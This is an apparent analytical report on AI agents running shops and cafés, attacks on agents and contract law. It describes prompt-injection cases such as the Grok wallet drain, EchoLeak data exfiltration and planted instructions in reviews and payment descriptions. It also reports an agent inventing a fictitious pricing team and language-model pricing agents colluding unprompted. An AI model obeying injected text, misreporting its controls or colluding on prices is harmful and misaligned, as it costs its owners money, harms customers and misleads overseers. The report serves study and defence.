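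Another episode in the same report shows the reverse of the mismatch that Cartagena and Teixeira measured. When an Andon Labs employee asked who made sure an agent's prices were fair, the agent described a nonexistent pricing team that reviewed every change and, when pressed, named its four members. A company has to inspect the software to find out which controls apply to its agent, because the agent's own description may be made up.

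### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and instructions to make a profit (News Anyway, *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores*, 2026). Luna chose the goods, set the prices and interviewed the staff. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna soon placed some large unnecessary orders and forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

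In the spring, Luna calculated that the shop needed to make about $500 a day to cover its monthly expenses, Accounting Today reported. After five months it had taken in about $20,000, or roughly $130 a day, and a little over $60,000 of the budget remained, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Running the AI had cost about as much as the shop had taken in. Luna was also asking $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. This mistake is easier to correct than Claudius's underpricing, because an overpriced book stays on the shelf and someone can still change the label.

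The shop's true loss is probably larger than the fall in Luna's budget, because Andon Labs must have paid some of the bills separately. If the takings went back into the budget, the shop spent about $60,000 in five months. The AI cost $20,000, and rent at $7,500 a month came to $37,500. That would leave $2,500 for all the stock and wages, which is not believable.

Andon Café opened in Stockholm in mid-April with a budget of just over $21,000 and an agent called Mona that ran on Google's Gemini. Baristas made the coffee and Mona managed almost everything else. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports revenue of more than $4,000 in the first 14 days. Two unusual deals appear to account for nearly a third of it. One man paid $952 for 300 redeemable codes, and a start-up paid $317 to put its name on a pastry for three months. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026)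 reported that by May the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left.

*Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) blames that spending on needless supplies. The Associated Press story it relies on attributes much of the money spent to one-time set-up costs, which any new café would have.

Many of the surplus orders would have looked sensible one at a time. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of employees. It placed ten orders with one supplier of disposables in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery. The likely explanation, according to Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs, is that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and when an earlier order dropped out of that text, Mona no longer had any record of it. A limit on the size of each order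 would not catch this, because the error lies in the total. The supplier would probably not catch it either, because a distributor would see a café that wants 3,000 gloves as a good customer.

Mona also missed its main wholesaler's ordering deadlines five times and made up the shortage with expensive emergency deliveries. One arrived at 5 a.m. and brought a barista in on his day off.

Mona did not always find a good remedy for a bad order. The software developer Willison (2026), in *5th May 2026*, quotes Andon Labs' own account of how Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, but they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas displayed such purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame". The vending agent could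 get out of its Happy Hour by cancelling orders that existed only as records, but cancelling an order does not remove goods that have already been delivered.

Later in the year Mona made the opposite mistake. In Kenh14's Vietnamese report *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"*, a barista says the agent stopped buying pastries and fresh food in the summer because too much of it went to waste. Office workers and families then came in at lunchtime, found nothing to eat and left. The report is second-hand and muddles the café's dates, but *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) also describes a lack of customers. In November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in. Andon Labs had by then moved Mona to a newer, better model from OpenAI, but this had not been enough to rescue the business.

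### From a small shop to a commercial system

Neither business can be compared with a similar one run by a person, so nobody can tell how much of the loss the agent caused. A person might also lose money selling soap dispensers and board games at that rent. The founders told Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) that they wanted to stress-test the agent rather than earn retail margins. They also have a product to sell. Slashdot notes that in September Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform on which other companies can hand their operations to agents. World Journal's *AI當老闆也會炒人 全美首店開業4個月卻虧4萬元* calls the San Francisco shop clever marketing, and the company probably gets more publicity from an amusing failure than it would from an ordinary success.

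People supervise the shops more than the headlines suggest. Fortune (2026) describes the premise as having no human decision-makers, but World Journal reports that a co-founder said people always oversee high-stakes decisions. Automatic checks compare Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alert staff, who can step in. Luna "fired" an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after Andon Labs prompted it to look for its own attendance policy, which it had lost track of, and to consider whether the worker was a good fit. Andon Labs then reviewed Luna's recommendation and carried out the dismissal. It also intervened several times over employment law, etailment reports. The results might have been much worse without this supervision, and the published figures cannot show by how much.

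The vending trials are biased in the other direction because their customers were unusually hostile. Andon Labs says that on most days several people tried to trick each of its agents, and it accepts that this makes the trials less realistic. Anthropic chose not to add new defences against such attempts in the second phase. Any failure rate measured in these trials would therefore be too high for an ordinary shop, at least until the shop's customers learn they are bargaining with an AI.

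Small trials are worst at estimating rare and expensive errors. If an agent handled 2,000 sales without a mistake, a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials) would put the upper limit on its error rate at 0.15%, with 95% confidence. The café, at ten sales a day, would need 200 days to reach 2,000. The glove distributor takes 40 orders an hour around the clock, or 960 a day, so an error rate of 0.15% would still mean more than one bad order a day. And 2,000 good sales in a calm period would provide almost no evidence of how the agent would perform when a supplier changes its data feed.

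The agents in these shops also had much broader authority than most companies would grant. Claudius could negotiate with a customer and change the price in the same conversation, and nearly all of its giveaways depended on its ability to do both. In Alibaba's pricing system, a model picks a discount and code keeps it within fixed limits, with no customer negotiation. That system increased sales in a controlled live test, whereas none of the trial shops was a controlled test. The two designs leave very different decisions to the model, so the system's success is consistent with the shops' failures.

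A single case proves that a failure can happen, though, so the trials are useful even to a company that will never let an agent run a whole shop. The company can check whether its own software would have stopped each thing that Claudius, Luna and Mona did. Some of the remedies would be weaker than they sound at the glove distributor. Anthropic reduced sales at a loss partly by showing Claudius what each item had cost. The same display would have shown the distributor's agent a cost of $4, so a price of $5 would have seemed to leave a healthy margin.

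## How customers, suppliers and other automated traders respond to an agent

Shoppers, resellers and competitors' software can read the agent's $5 price for a case of gloves and act on it within minutes. The loss model treated these outsiders as a steady 40 orders an hour. In practice, some of them will try to make the agent act against its owner's wishes. Others will only pursue their own business interests, but their reactions will change the sales figures and market prices that the agent reads next.

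### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Persuasion, the simplest form of manipulation, was enough to get discounts and free goods from the Project Vend agent. *Prompt injection* is more specific to language models. An attacker places text in material the AI will read, such as a product review or a supplier's email, and the AI wrongly treats it as instructions. The model receives this material together with its owner's instructions and, as *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains, has no reliable way to treat only the owner's instructions as orders.

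An attacker's potential gain depends on what the system can do. A retrieval assistant can only provide information, so an attacker tries to make it disclose information such as another customer's contract price, or give a false answer that a person will act on. A transactional agent can transfer money, release goods or lower a price itself, so the attacker does not have to deceive a person as well.

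Security engineers call such a system a *confused deputy*, meaning a program that someone else induces to use its authority on their behalf. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 using the example of a compiler, a program that turns code into runnable software. The compiler had permission to write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. A user told it to save some output under the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records even though every permission check worked as designed.

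In May 2026, an attacker used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to get a separate trading bot, Bankrbot, to transfer cryptocurrency. Grok had a wallet that Bankrbot operated on instructions posted on the social network X. The attacker sent the wallet a digital membership token that unlocked its transfer functions, BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports, then asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Grok's public reply contained a plain instruction to Bankrbot, which carried it out and sent the attacker 3 billion tokens. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. Bankrbot's founder said about 80% of the funds were later returned.

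Grok had only answered a question in text, as a retrieval assistant does. The money moved because a second program treated that text as an order from the wallet's owner. So to tell whether an assistant is harmless, a company needs to know both what tools the assistant has and which other programs read its answers.

### How often injection succeeds

Wang and colleagues tested attacks on shopping agents in a working copy of an online shop. The attackers could control only reviews, ratings and product details, as an ordinary reviewer or seller can. The researchers applied 22 attack templates to each of 12 product categories, giving 264 cases. They ran each case three times on four combinations of agent and model, using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for a total of 3,168 runs. When the malicious text was in the shop's pages, the attack succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the combination.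 In a comparison where the attacker could alter the user's own request, the range was 77% to 92%.

Many of the successful attacks would have been hard to notice. Attacks aimed at the user succeeded about half the time but disrupted the user's task in only about 19% of runs. One template tried to make the agent buy a product the attacker preferred. It worked in 71% to 79% of runs when that product was of the kind the user wanted, and in about 30% when it came from another category. A buyer who asked for gloves and received gloves has little reason to look further, and a competitor whose gloves were a better match loses the sale without finding out.

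A more competent agent may be easier to exploit. When Wang and colleagues started an agent at the malicious text instead of the shop's home page, the attack's success rate rose from 71% to 97%, apparently because the agent could no longer fail to reach the text.

A public competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), produced much lower figures. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 simulated scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the model carried out the harmful action and concealed it in its final reply. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that call business tools were more vulnerable (4.8%) than agents that write code (2.5%).

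Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from what they counted. Wang and colleagues chose a small set of templates after pilot runs, whereas the competition's total includes every participant's failed attempts. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had already succeeded at least once, the success rate was only 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 but 53% against Qwen3 VL 235B, the most vulnerable model. Vulnerability therefore depends heavily on the model. General ability is a poor guide to it, since the correlation between attack success rates and models' scores on a hard science test was weak and not statistically significant.

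Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know less, but they can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, 139 attempts give about a 50% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995^139). At 8.5%, eight attempts are enough. Attacks are no less likely to succeed against a retrieval assistant that reads the same emails and reviews, but a single success usually gains the attacker less.

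Some attackers already target agents that can pay. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes live websites that pose as software documentation and contain hidden instructions for AI agents to buy a $3 licence. Zscaler, which sells protection against such sites, tested 26 models in a sandbox with no real money and no spending limit, and 4 of them paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but for larger amounts than requested, so there is no evidence that an agent in real use has paid. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, a Zscaler director suggested that the attackers may request small sums to stay within agents' usual spending limits.

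A signed mandate, which records what a person has authorised an agent to buy, can also fail to protect the buyer. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) found that, in Google's payment protocol, a prompt injection can change the agent's choice before anyone signs. Some fraud needs no injection. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) notes that overcharging and duplicate billing have long occurred in card payments, but automated counterparties can now attempt them at machine speed. Checking the counterparty's identity does not prevent this, because the fraud is committed by the supplier the agent meant to pay.

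### When both sides use agents

Sellers can also influence a buyer's agent with ordinary sales talk. To study this, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents represented customers and businesses. A customer's agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay. The goods were restaurant meals and contractors' services, and the larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers scored each purchase as

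utility = value × fit − price

where fit was 1 if the purchase met every one of the customer's requirements and 0 if it missed any. An agent that bought the wrong meal therefore lost its customer the full price.

One experiment compared honest business descriptions with five manipulative versions, which used false credentials, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors, a weaker prompt injection, or a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted ordinary persuasion but showed some weakness against the stronger injection. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and injection often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business.

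A model that resists deception can still make poor purchases. Every model chose the first offer it received 60% to 100% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some conditions. Responding first gave a business 10 to 30 times the chance of a sale. A glove supplier could therefore win an order by answering a second sooner than a cheaper rival. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit also fell, by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

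These were 2025 models in a market where no participant learned from experience. The first-offer problem also looks fairly easy to reduce, since ordinary software could hold offers until several had arrived. But a company would first have to know its agent had the problem, and a log of completed purchases would not show the offers that came too late.

A stronger agent can get better results than a weaker one even when everyone behaves well. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was a week-long market for the used belongings of 69 employees, held in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and an agent with a $100 budget then traded for them without asking for approval. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. In total, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

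Anthropic also ran three parallel markets whose deals did not count. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, or Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The mean price was about $20, so each difference was roughly an eighth of that. One seller's broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus selling and $38 with Haiku selling. Instructions to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference.

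The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the two mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance.

The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and a used bicycle has no clear market price. The glove distributor can spot a bad deal more easily because it can compare a supplier's offer with old invoices. Small overpayments would still be hard to notice in any single order. If a weak purchasing agent paid 1% too much for gloves that cost $48 a case, the distributor would lose about $460 a day on 960 cases.

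### Leaks from read-only assistants

An attacker who wants information may not need a transactional agent. In 2025 the security company Aim Security reported a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and documents. The attacker only had to send an email. If Copilot used that email to answer a later question, the email's text could make it put confidential data in an image link. The employee's software then fetched the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker (*EchoLeak*, 2025).

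*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no attack on a customer. In the researchers' repeated tests, a related attack on ChatGPT's research tool succeeded every time when the tool had access to a Gmail account.

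The EchoLeak attack could leak data through Copilot without changing any business record, because the software that displayed Copilot's answers could contact an outside address. A company that calls an assistant "read-only" has usually checked what it can write to the company's own systems, but that check doesn't cover what the assistant can send out.

A retrieval assistant can also deliver an attack to its own user. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test that their security company, Blue41, ran at a Dutch online bank. Blue41 sent €0.02 to a customer's account, with instructions to the AI in the payment description. When the customer asked for a list of recent transactions, the bank's assistant presented a personalised phishing message. The attacker could get the money only if the customer believed the message, whereas EchoLeak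 did not depend on deceiving anyone because the disclosure was itself the harm.

The glove distributor's agent therefore puts money and goods at much greater risk than its retrieval assistant does, but the two differ little in their risk to confidential information. The assistant can read what every hospital pays and what every supplier charges. A competitor that obtained those prices could undercut the distributor on each contract for months, which might cost the distributor more than six hours of gloves priced at $5.

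### Prices and orders that feed back

A retrieval assistant can read competitors' prices without affecting them, but when an agent also sets prices, the competitors' prices it reads next already reflect their reactions to its last change. Two such programs can push each other's prices to absurd levels.

In April 2011 two sellers on Amazon offered new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a biology textbook, for millions of dollars. The biologist Michael Eisen followed the prices and worked out the rules behind them. One seller's software set its price each day at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other seller's software set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Eisen guessed that this seller had no copy and planned to buy one from its competitor if an order came in. Either rule makes sense against a human competitor. Together they multiplied the price by

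0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

in every round, an increase of about 27% a day. The higher price went from about $2.2 million on 8 April to $23.7 million on 18 April, after which someone noticed. If the two multipliers had come to less than 1, the price would have fallen towards zero instead, and buyers would have taken advantage of it long before then.

Such encounters between programs are common. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research from 2016 that found repricing software widespread on Amazon's marketplace. Minimum and maximum prices would have stopped the textbook loop early, but they don't remove all the feedback. Suppose that two of the glove distributor's competitors use software that responds to its $5 price by cutting their own prices to a preset minimum of $50. Someone then repairs the supplier's data feed. If the distributor's agent also matches the lowest competing price, it will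 now charge $50 instead of $60. The competitors' software will match that price in turn, so all three companies will stay at $50 even though the original error has been fixed.

A brief price drop can also distort orders to suppliers. Suppose the distributor's reordering software aims to keep two weeks of stock, based on average daily sales over the past seven days. At 960 cases a day, that is 13,440 cases. If the $5 price brings in 400 orders an hour for six hours, the higher average raises the target to 17,760. The distributor replaces the cases it has sold and orders 4,320 more to meet demand that ended when the price went back up. Its supplier sees a jump in orders and may raise its own stock target for the same reason. Swings in orders can grow this way from one company to the next, which supply-chain researchers call the *bullwhip effect*.

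*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models make the effect worse. The researchers used the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order every week. Deliveries typically take two weeks, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players pay for surplus stock and late orders. The researchers put a separate AI agent in each role and repeated the same 25-week game 30 times.

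| Model in all four roles | Average total cost | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 |

On average, GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% below those of Georgia Tech student teams who had played under the same conditions, and Qwen's were 77% below. But GPT-5 mini's most expensive run cost more than twice its average. Customer demand was identical in every run, so the differences between runs came from the models' own decisions. In Qwen's runs, the retailer's orders varied little from run to run, while those of companies further up the supply chain varied much more, and the variation grew over the weeks.

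Asking the model for 10 or even 100 answers and taking the most common one did not make the orders more stable. Long and colleagues conclude that the instability is not just random noise. The models lacked a sound ordering policy, and they overreacted to backlogs or failed to account for goods already on the way. Capping orders at a fixed budget worked better, cutting average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but only 3% for Qwen.

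Long and colleagues argue that a company can't use an agent that is cheap on average but occasionally erratic. Their own figures make that less certain, because Qwen's most expensive run still cost less than half the average that the comparison implies for the student teams. Before rejecting such an agent, a company would want to know how much the worst human team's run cost.

### High prices without an agreement

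Feedback can also settle at a comfortable level for the sellers. Suppose the distributor has one competitor, each sells 960 cases a day at $60, and gloves cost both of them $48. If both charged $70 and customers kept buying, each would earn $21,120 a day instead of $11,520. Either could then drop to $69, take all the customers and earn $40,320, but only until the other noticed and went back to $60. Charging $70 is worthwhile for a seller if

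δ ≥ (40,320 − 21,120) / (40,320 − 11,520) = 2/3

where δ is how much the seller values a dollar of profit one period later. If the competitor takes a year to react, a seller short of cash might well undercut. If the competitor's software reacts within an hour, the same threshold applies to an hour's delay, and hardly any business discounts its profits by a third in an hour. Fast automatic pricing can therefore support high prices even if the two companies never communicate.

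Pricing programs can arrive at prices above the competitive level without being programmed to cooperate, which economists call *algorithmic collusion*. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) traces the main experiments. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed the effect in a simulated market, using simple learning programs that tried out prices and kept track of how profitable each one was. Fish and colleagues then replaced these programs with language models, which quickly did the same without an instruction to collude. Small, seemingly harmless changes in the wording of the instructions also affected how high the prices went.

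More recent results are mixed. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers, and at least one model kept prices above the competitive level in both, so adding a third seller does not always restore competition. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that most experiments use identical or nearly identical agents. When one agent is less patient than the other, it has more reason to undercut, and high prices become harder to sustain. Real competitors differ in their models, instructions and data, so experiments with matched agents probably overstate the risk of collusion. The results would be more relevant if most sellers in a market bought the same pricing agent.

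The best-known legal dispute about pricing software involved RealPage, a vendor used by competing landlords, whose software recommended rents and did not need to execute anything. The US Justice Department and North Carolina accused the company of using confidential data from those landlords to push rents up. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used the software for about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

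A federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to stop using landlords' non-public data in this way. In October another federal judge gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million with renters who had sued dozens of landlords (Monterose, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*, 2026). The settling defendants deny the allegations, and the court had not decided who was right, according to the official website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*).

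The dispute shows the limits of keeping a person in charge of the final price. A landlord who reviews each recommended rent can catch one that is absurd for the apartment, but cannot tell from it whether competitors are receiving similar advice based on each other's private data. If enough people follow its advice, a system that only recommends prices can affect a market as much as one that publishes them itself. But the case against RealPage rested on shared confidential data, so the settlements offer little guidance on two glove distributors whose agents read only public prices and reach $70 independently.

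## Who is bound and who pays when an agent makes a deal

By the time someone notices the $5 price, the distributor's web shop has sold 240 cases of gloves. The loss of $10,320 assumes that the distributor has to supply them all. Whether it has to is a legal question, and the answer would differ if an AI system had only misquoted the price.

### A wrong statement and a concluded contract

A company that gives a customer wrong information may owe compensation for what the customer lost by relying on it, but if the company makes a contract on bad terms, it owes the customer the deal itself or its value in money. Suppose a hospital asks the chatbot on a distributor's website for the price of a case of gloves, is told $5, and then finds a price of $60 at the checkout. The hospital has lost a few minutes. If the distributor instead accepts the hospital's order for 100 cases at $5 each and then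 refuses to deliver, the hospital can buy the gloves elsewhere at $60 a case and claim the extra $5,500.

The best-known case about a chatbot's wrong statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada refused. According to a page linked in the chatbot's answer, the policy did not cover completed trips.

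The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it was careless in making the statement, that they reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused them a loss. Air Canada's main argument against reasonable reliance was that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the other page. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

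Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

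The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, relying on contract terms that it never showed to the tribunal. The decision's arithmetic is also off, since the fares and taxes it lists give damages of $670.88, not the $650.88 awarded.

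Still, the chatbot Moffatt used was in effect a retrieval assistant. It could not sell a ticket or grant a refund, and no employee checked its answers before customers saw them. The award also gave Moffatt roughly what the chatbot had promised, so liability for a wrong statement can be close to liability under a contract in practice. The remaining difference is that each customer who claims over a wrong statement has to prove reliance, by showing that the statement changed what they did and cost them money, whereas a customer with a contract only has to show the contract.

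An assistant that only employees can use may also lead to a contract. If a clerk quotes a caller the assistant's $5 price for gloves and the caller accepts, the clerk has probably sold the gloves at that price.

### Contracts that no person has read

Statutes have long allowed companies to make contracts through software. In the United States, 49 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, and New York has its own law. Under section 14 of the Act, two "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. An electronic agent is any program that starts an action or responds to a message without a person's review, so the term covers both a simple ordering system from 1999 and a language model with a "create order" function.

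The Act's official comments treat such a program as a tool, and the person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. By contrast, a human employee who exceeds their authority binds the employer only if the outsider had good reason to believe the employee had that authority. As of October 2025, courts had not yet applied these rules to autonomous AI systems, according to *The Next AI Frontier*, an analysis by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

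Suppose a hospital tells its AI purchasing agent to buy up to 20 cases of gloves, and the agent orders 200. Under the rules for human agents, the hospital could argue that the agent had no authority to buy more than 20. The distributor would reply that the hospital had given the agent a login that could order any quantity. If the law instead treats the agent as a tool, the order is the hospital's own, and the hospital would need another defence, such as mistake. Whichever way the law treats the agent, the hospital will probably have to pay unless the distributor had reason to suspect something was wrong.

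Section 10 of the Act mostly protects people who make errors when dealing with machines. A hospital clerk who types 100 instead of 10 can escape the order if the distributor's system gave no chance to catch or correct the error. To do so, the clerk must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the gloves, and not have benefited from them. The distributor cannot remove this right in its terms of sale, so a page that asks customers to confirm their orders has legal as well as practical value. Section 10 does not protect the distributor from its own agent's $5 price, because no individual made an error while dealing with someone else's system. The ordinary law of mistake applies instead.

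The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations' trade-law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024, is a template that has no force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to take them. However, the other party may not rely on an action if that person could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the person did not expect it.

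The distributor would have a fair case under the second condition against anyone who knew what gloves cost. The first could be harder to meet, and a surprising output is not enough by itself to release the operator. Changes of unit in a supplier's data are a common fault, so a customer could argue that a careful operator should have expected one eventually.

### Quoine v. B2C2 and the programmer's mind

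The leading judgment on mistakes in trades between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a maintenance lapse cut its own trading program off from outside price data, and most of the exchange's orders to trade between bitcoin and ether disappeared. The exchange's software then classed some customers who had borrowed to trade as unable to cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price to close their positions.

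That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software had a fallback. When it had too little market data, it offered ether at 10 bitcoin each. The market rate was about 0.04, so B2C2 received

10 / 0.04 = 250

times the going rate, or about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. No person on either side knew of the trades as they happened. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed them, although its terms described completed orders as irreversible. B2C2 sued, and a majority of four judges held Quoine liable, as Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports.

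Quoine's main defence was that the trades rested on a mistake. Asia Law Network explains that the doctrine of mistake did not apply because the customers whose accounts the software used had been wrong about how the platform worked, not about a term of the contract. The court also asked whether B2C2 had known of any mistake. Since only programs had taken part, it looked at the programmer, a Mr Boonen. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the test is whether the programmer knew, or had reason to know, that only a party acting under a mistake would ever accept the program's offer, and acted to take advantage of that mistake. Anything he learned from writing the program until the contract formed could count. Boonen did not meet the test.

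One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He thought any reasonable trader who learned of such a price would have immediately recognised a fundamental error, and that B2C2 should not be able to keep the proceeds merely because computers had done the trading. His view has considerable merit, because someone who sets a fallback price years in advance will rarely know which mistake will trigger it, so the majority's test makes it hard to cancel even an absurd trade between programs.

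### Why the test fits language models badly

The majority looked to the programmer because an algorithm generally does only what its programmer told it to do, according to RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial*. B2C2's program was *deterministic*, meaning the same inputs always produced the same output. Boonen had chosen the number 10 himself, so it made sense to ask why.

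*Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose mental state counts when an AI of this kind concludes a contract and no human takes part at the time. With a language model, there may be no such person. Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent finds gloves mispriced at $5 and orders 40 cases. The model's developer has never heard of the distributor. The employee who set up the agent told it to keep the stockroom full at the lowest cost. Neither decided to buy gloves at $5 or knew the price was wrong.

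If only human knowledge counts, the hospital can keep a bargain that its purchasing manager would have recognised as an error. It could even gain from keeping its staff uninformed. A court could instead look at the reasoning text that many models write before they act. If the agent wrote that the price was probably a mistake and that it should order before someone corrected it, that looks like knowledge. But such text is an uncertain record of why a model acted, and the same model might have placed the same order without writing any such reasoning.

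The operator's instructions are better evidence where they exist. A reseller that tells its agent to search for pricing errors and buy before the shop corrects them has the intention that the Singapore test requires. For other operators, a test based on what a reasonable buyer would have realised, such as Mance's or the UNCITRAL one, seems more workable because a court can apply it without examining the model's internals.

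The difficulty arises mainly when the *buyer* uses a language model. The law of mistake depends on what the other side knew. If the distributor's agent set the price and a person placed the order, the court can ask what that person knew, as it would have before such models existed.

### Can the distributor cancel the $5 orders?

The first question is whether a contract exists. In many legal systems, a price on a web page only invites customers to make offers, which the shop is free to refuse. Many shops also state in their terms that they accept an order only when they dispatch the goods. A distributor with such a term could decline any $5 order it had not yet dispatched, without having to prove that the price was a mistake. But if its agent answers each order within seconds with a message that the company has accepted it, the customer has a good argument that a contract already exists.

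Once there is a contract, it matters how obvious the error was. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. *Algorithmic Contracts* traces this rule to *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com*. In that early-2000s case, an online shop offered laser printers worth about 3,854 Singapore dollars for 66 dollars each, and six friends ordered 1,606 of them overnight. The court found that they knew the price was wrong and released the seller.

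American courts generally require less of the seller. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, a seller who made a serious mistake can escape the contract if the buyer had reason to know of the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair, provided the seller had not taken on the risk of the mistake. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a newspaper's error led a car dealer to advertise a used Jaguar at $25,995 instead of $37,995. California's Supreme Court let the dealer out of the contract even though the buyer had not known of the error, and it did not treat ordinary carelessness as a reason to refuse.

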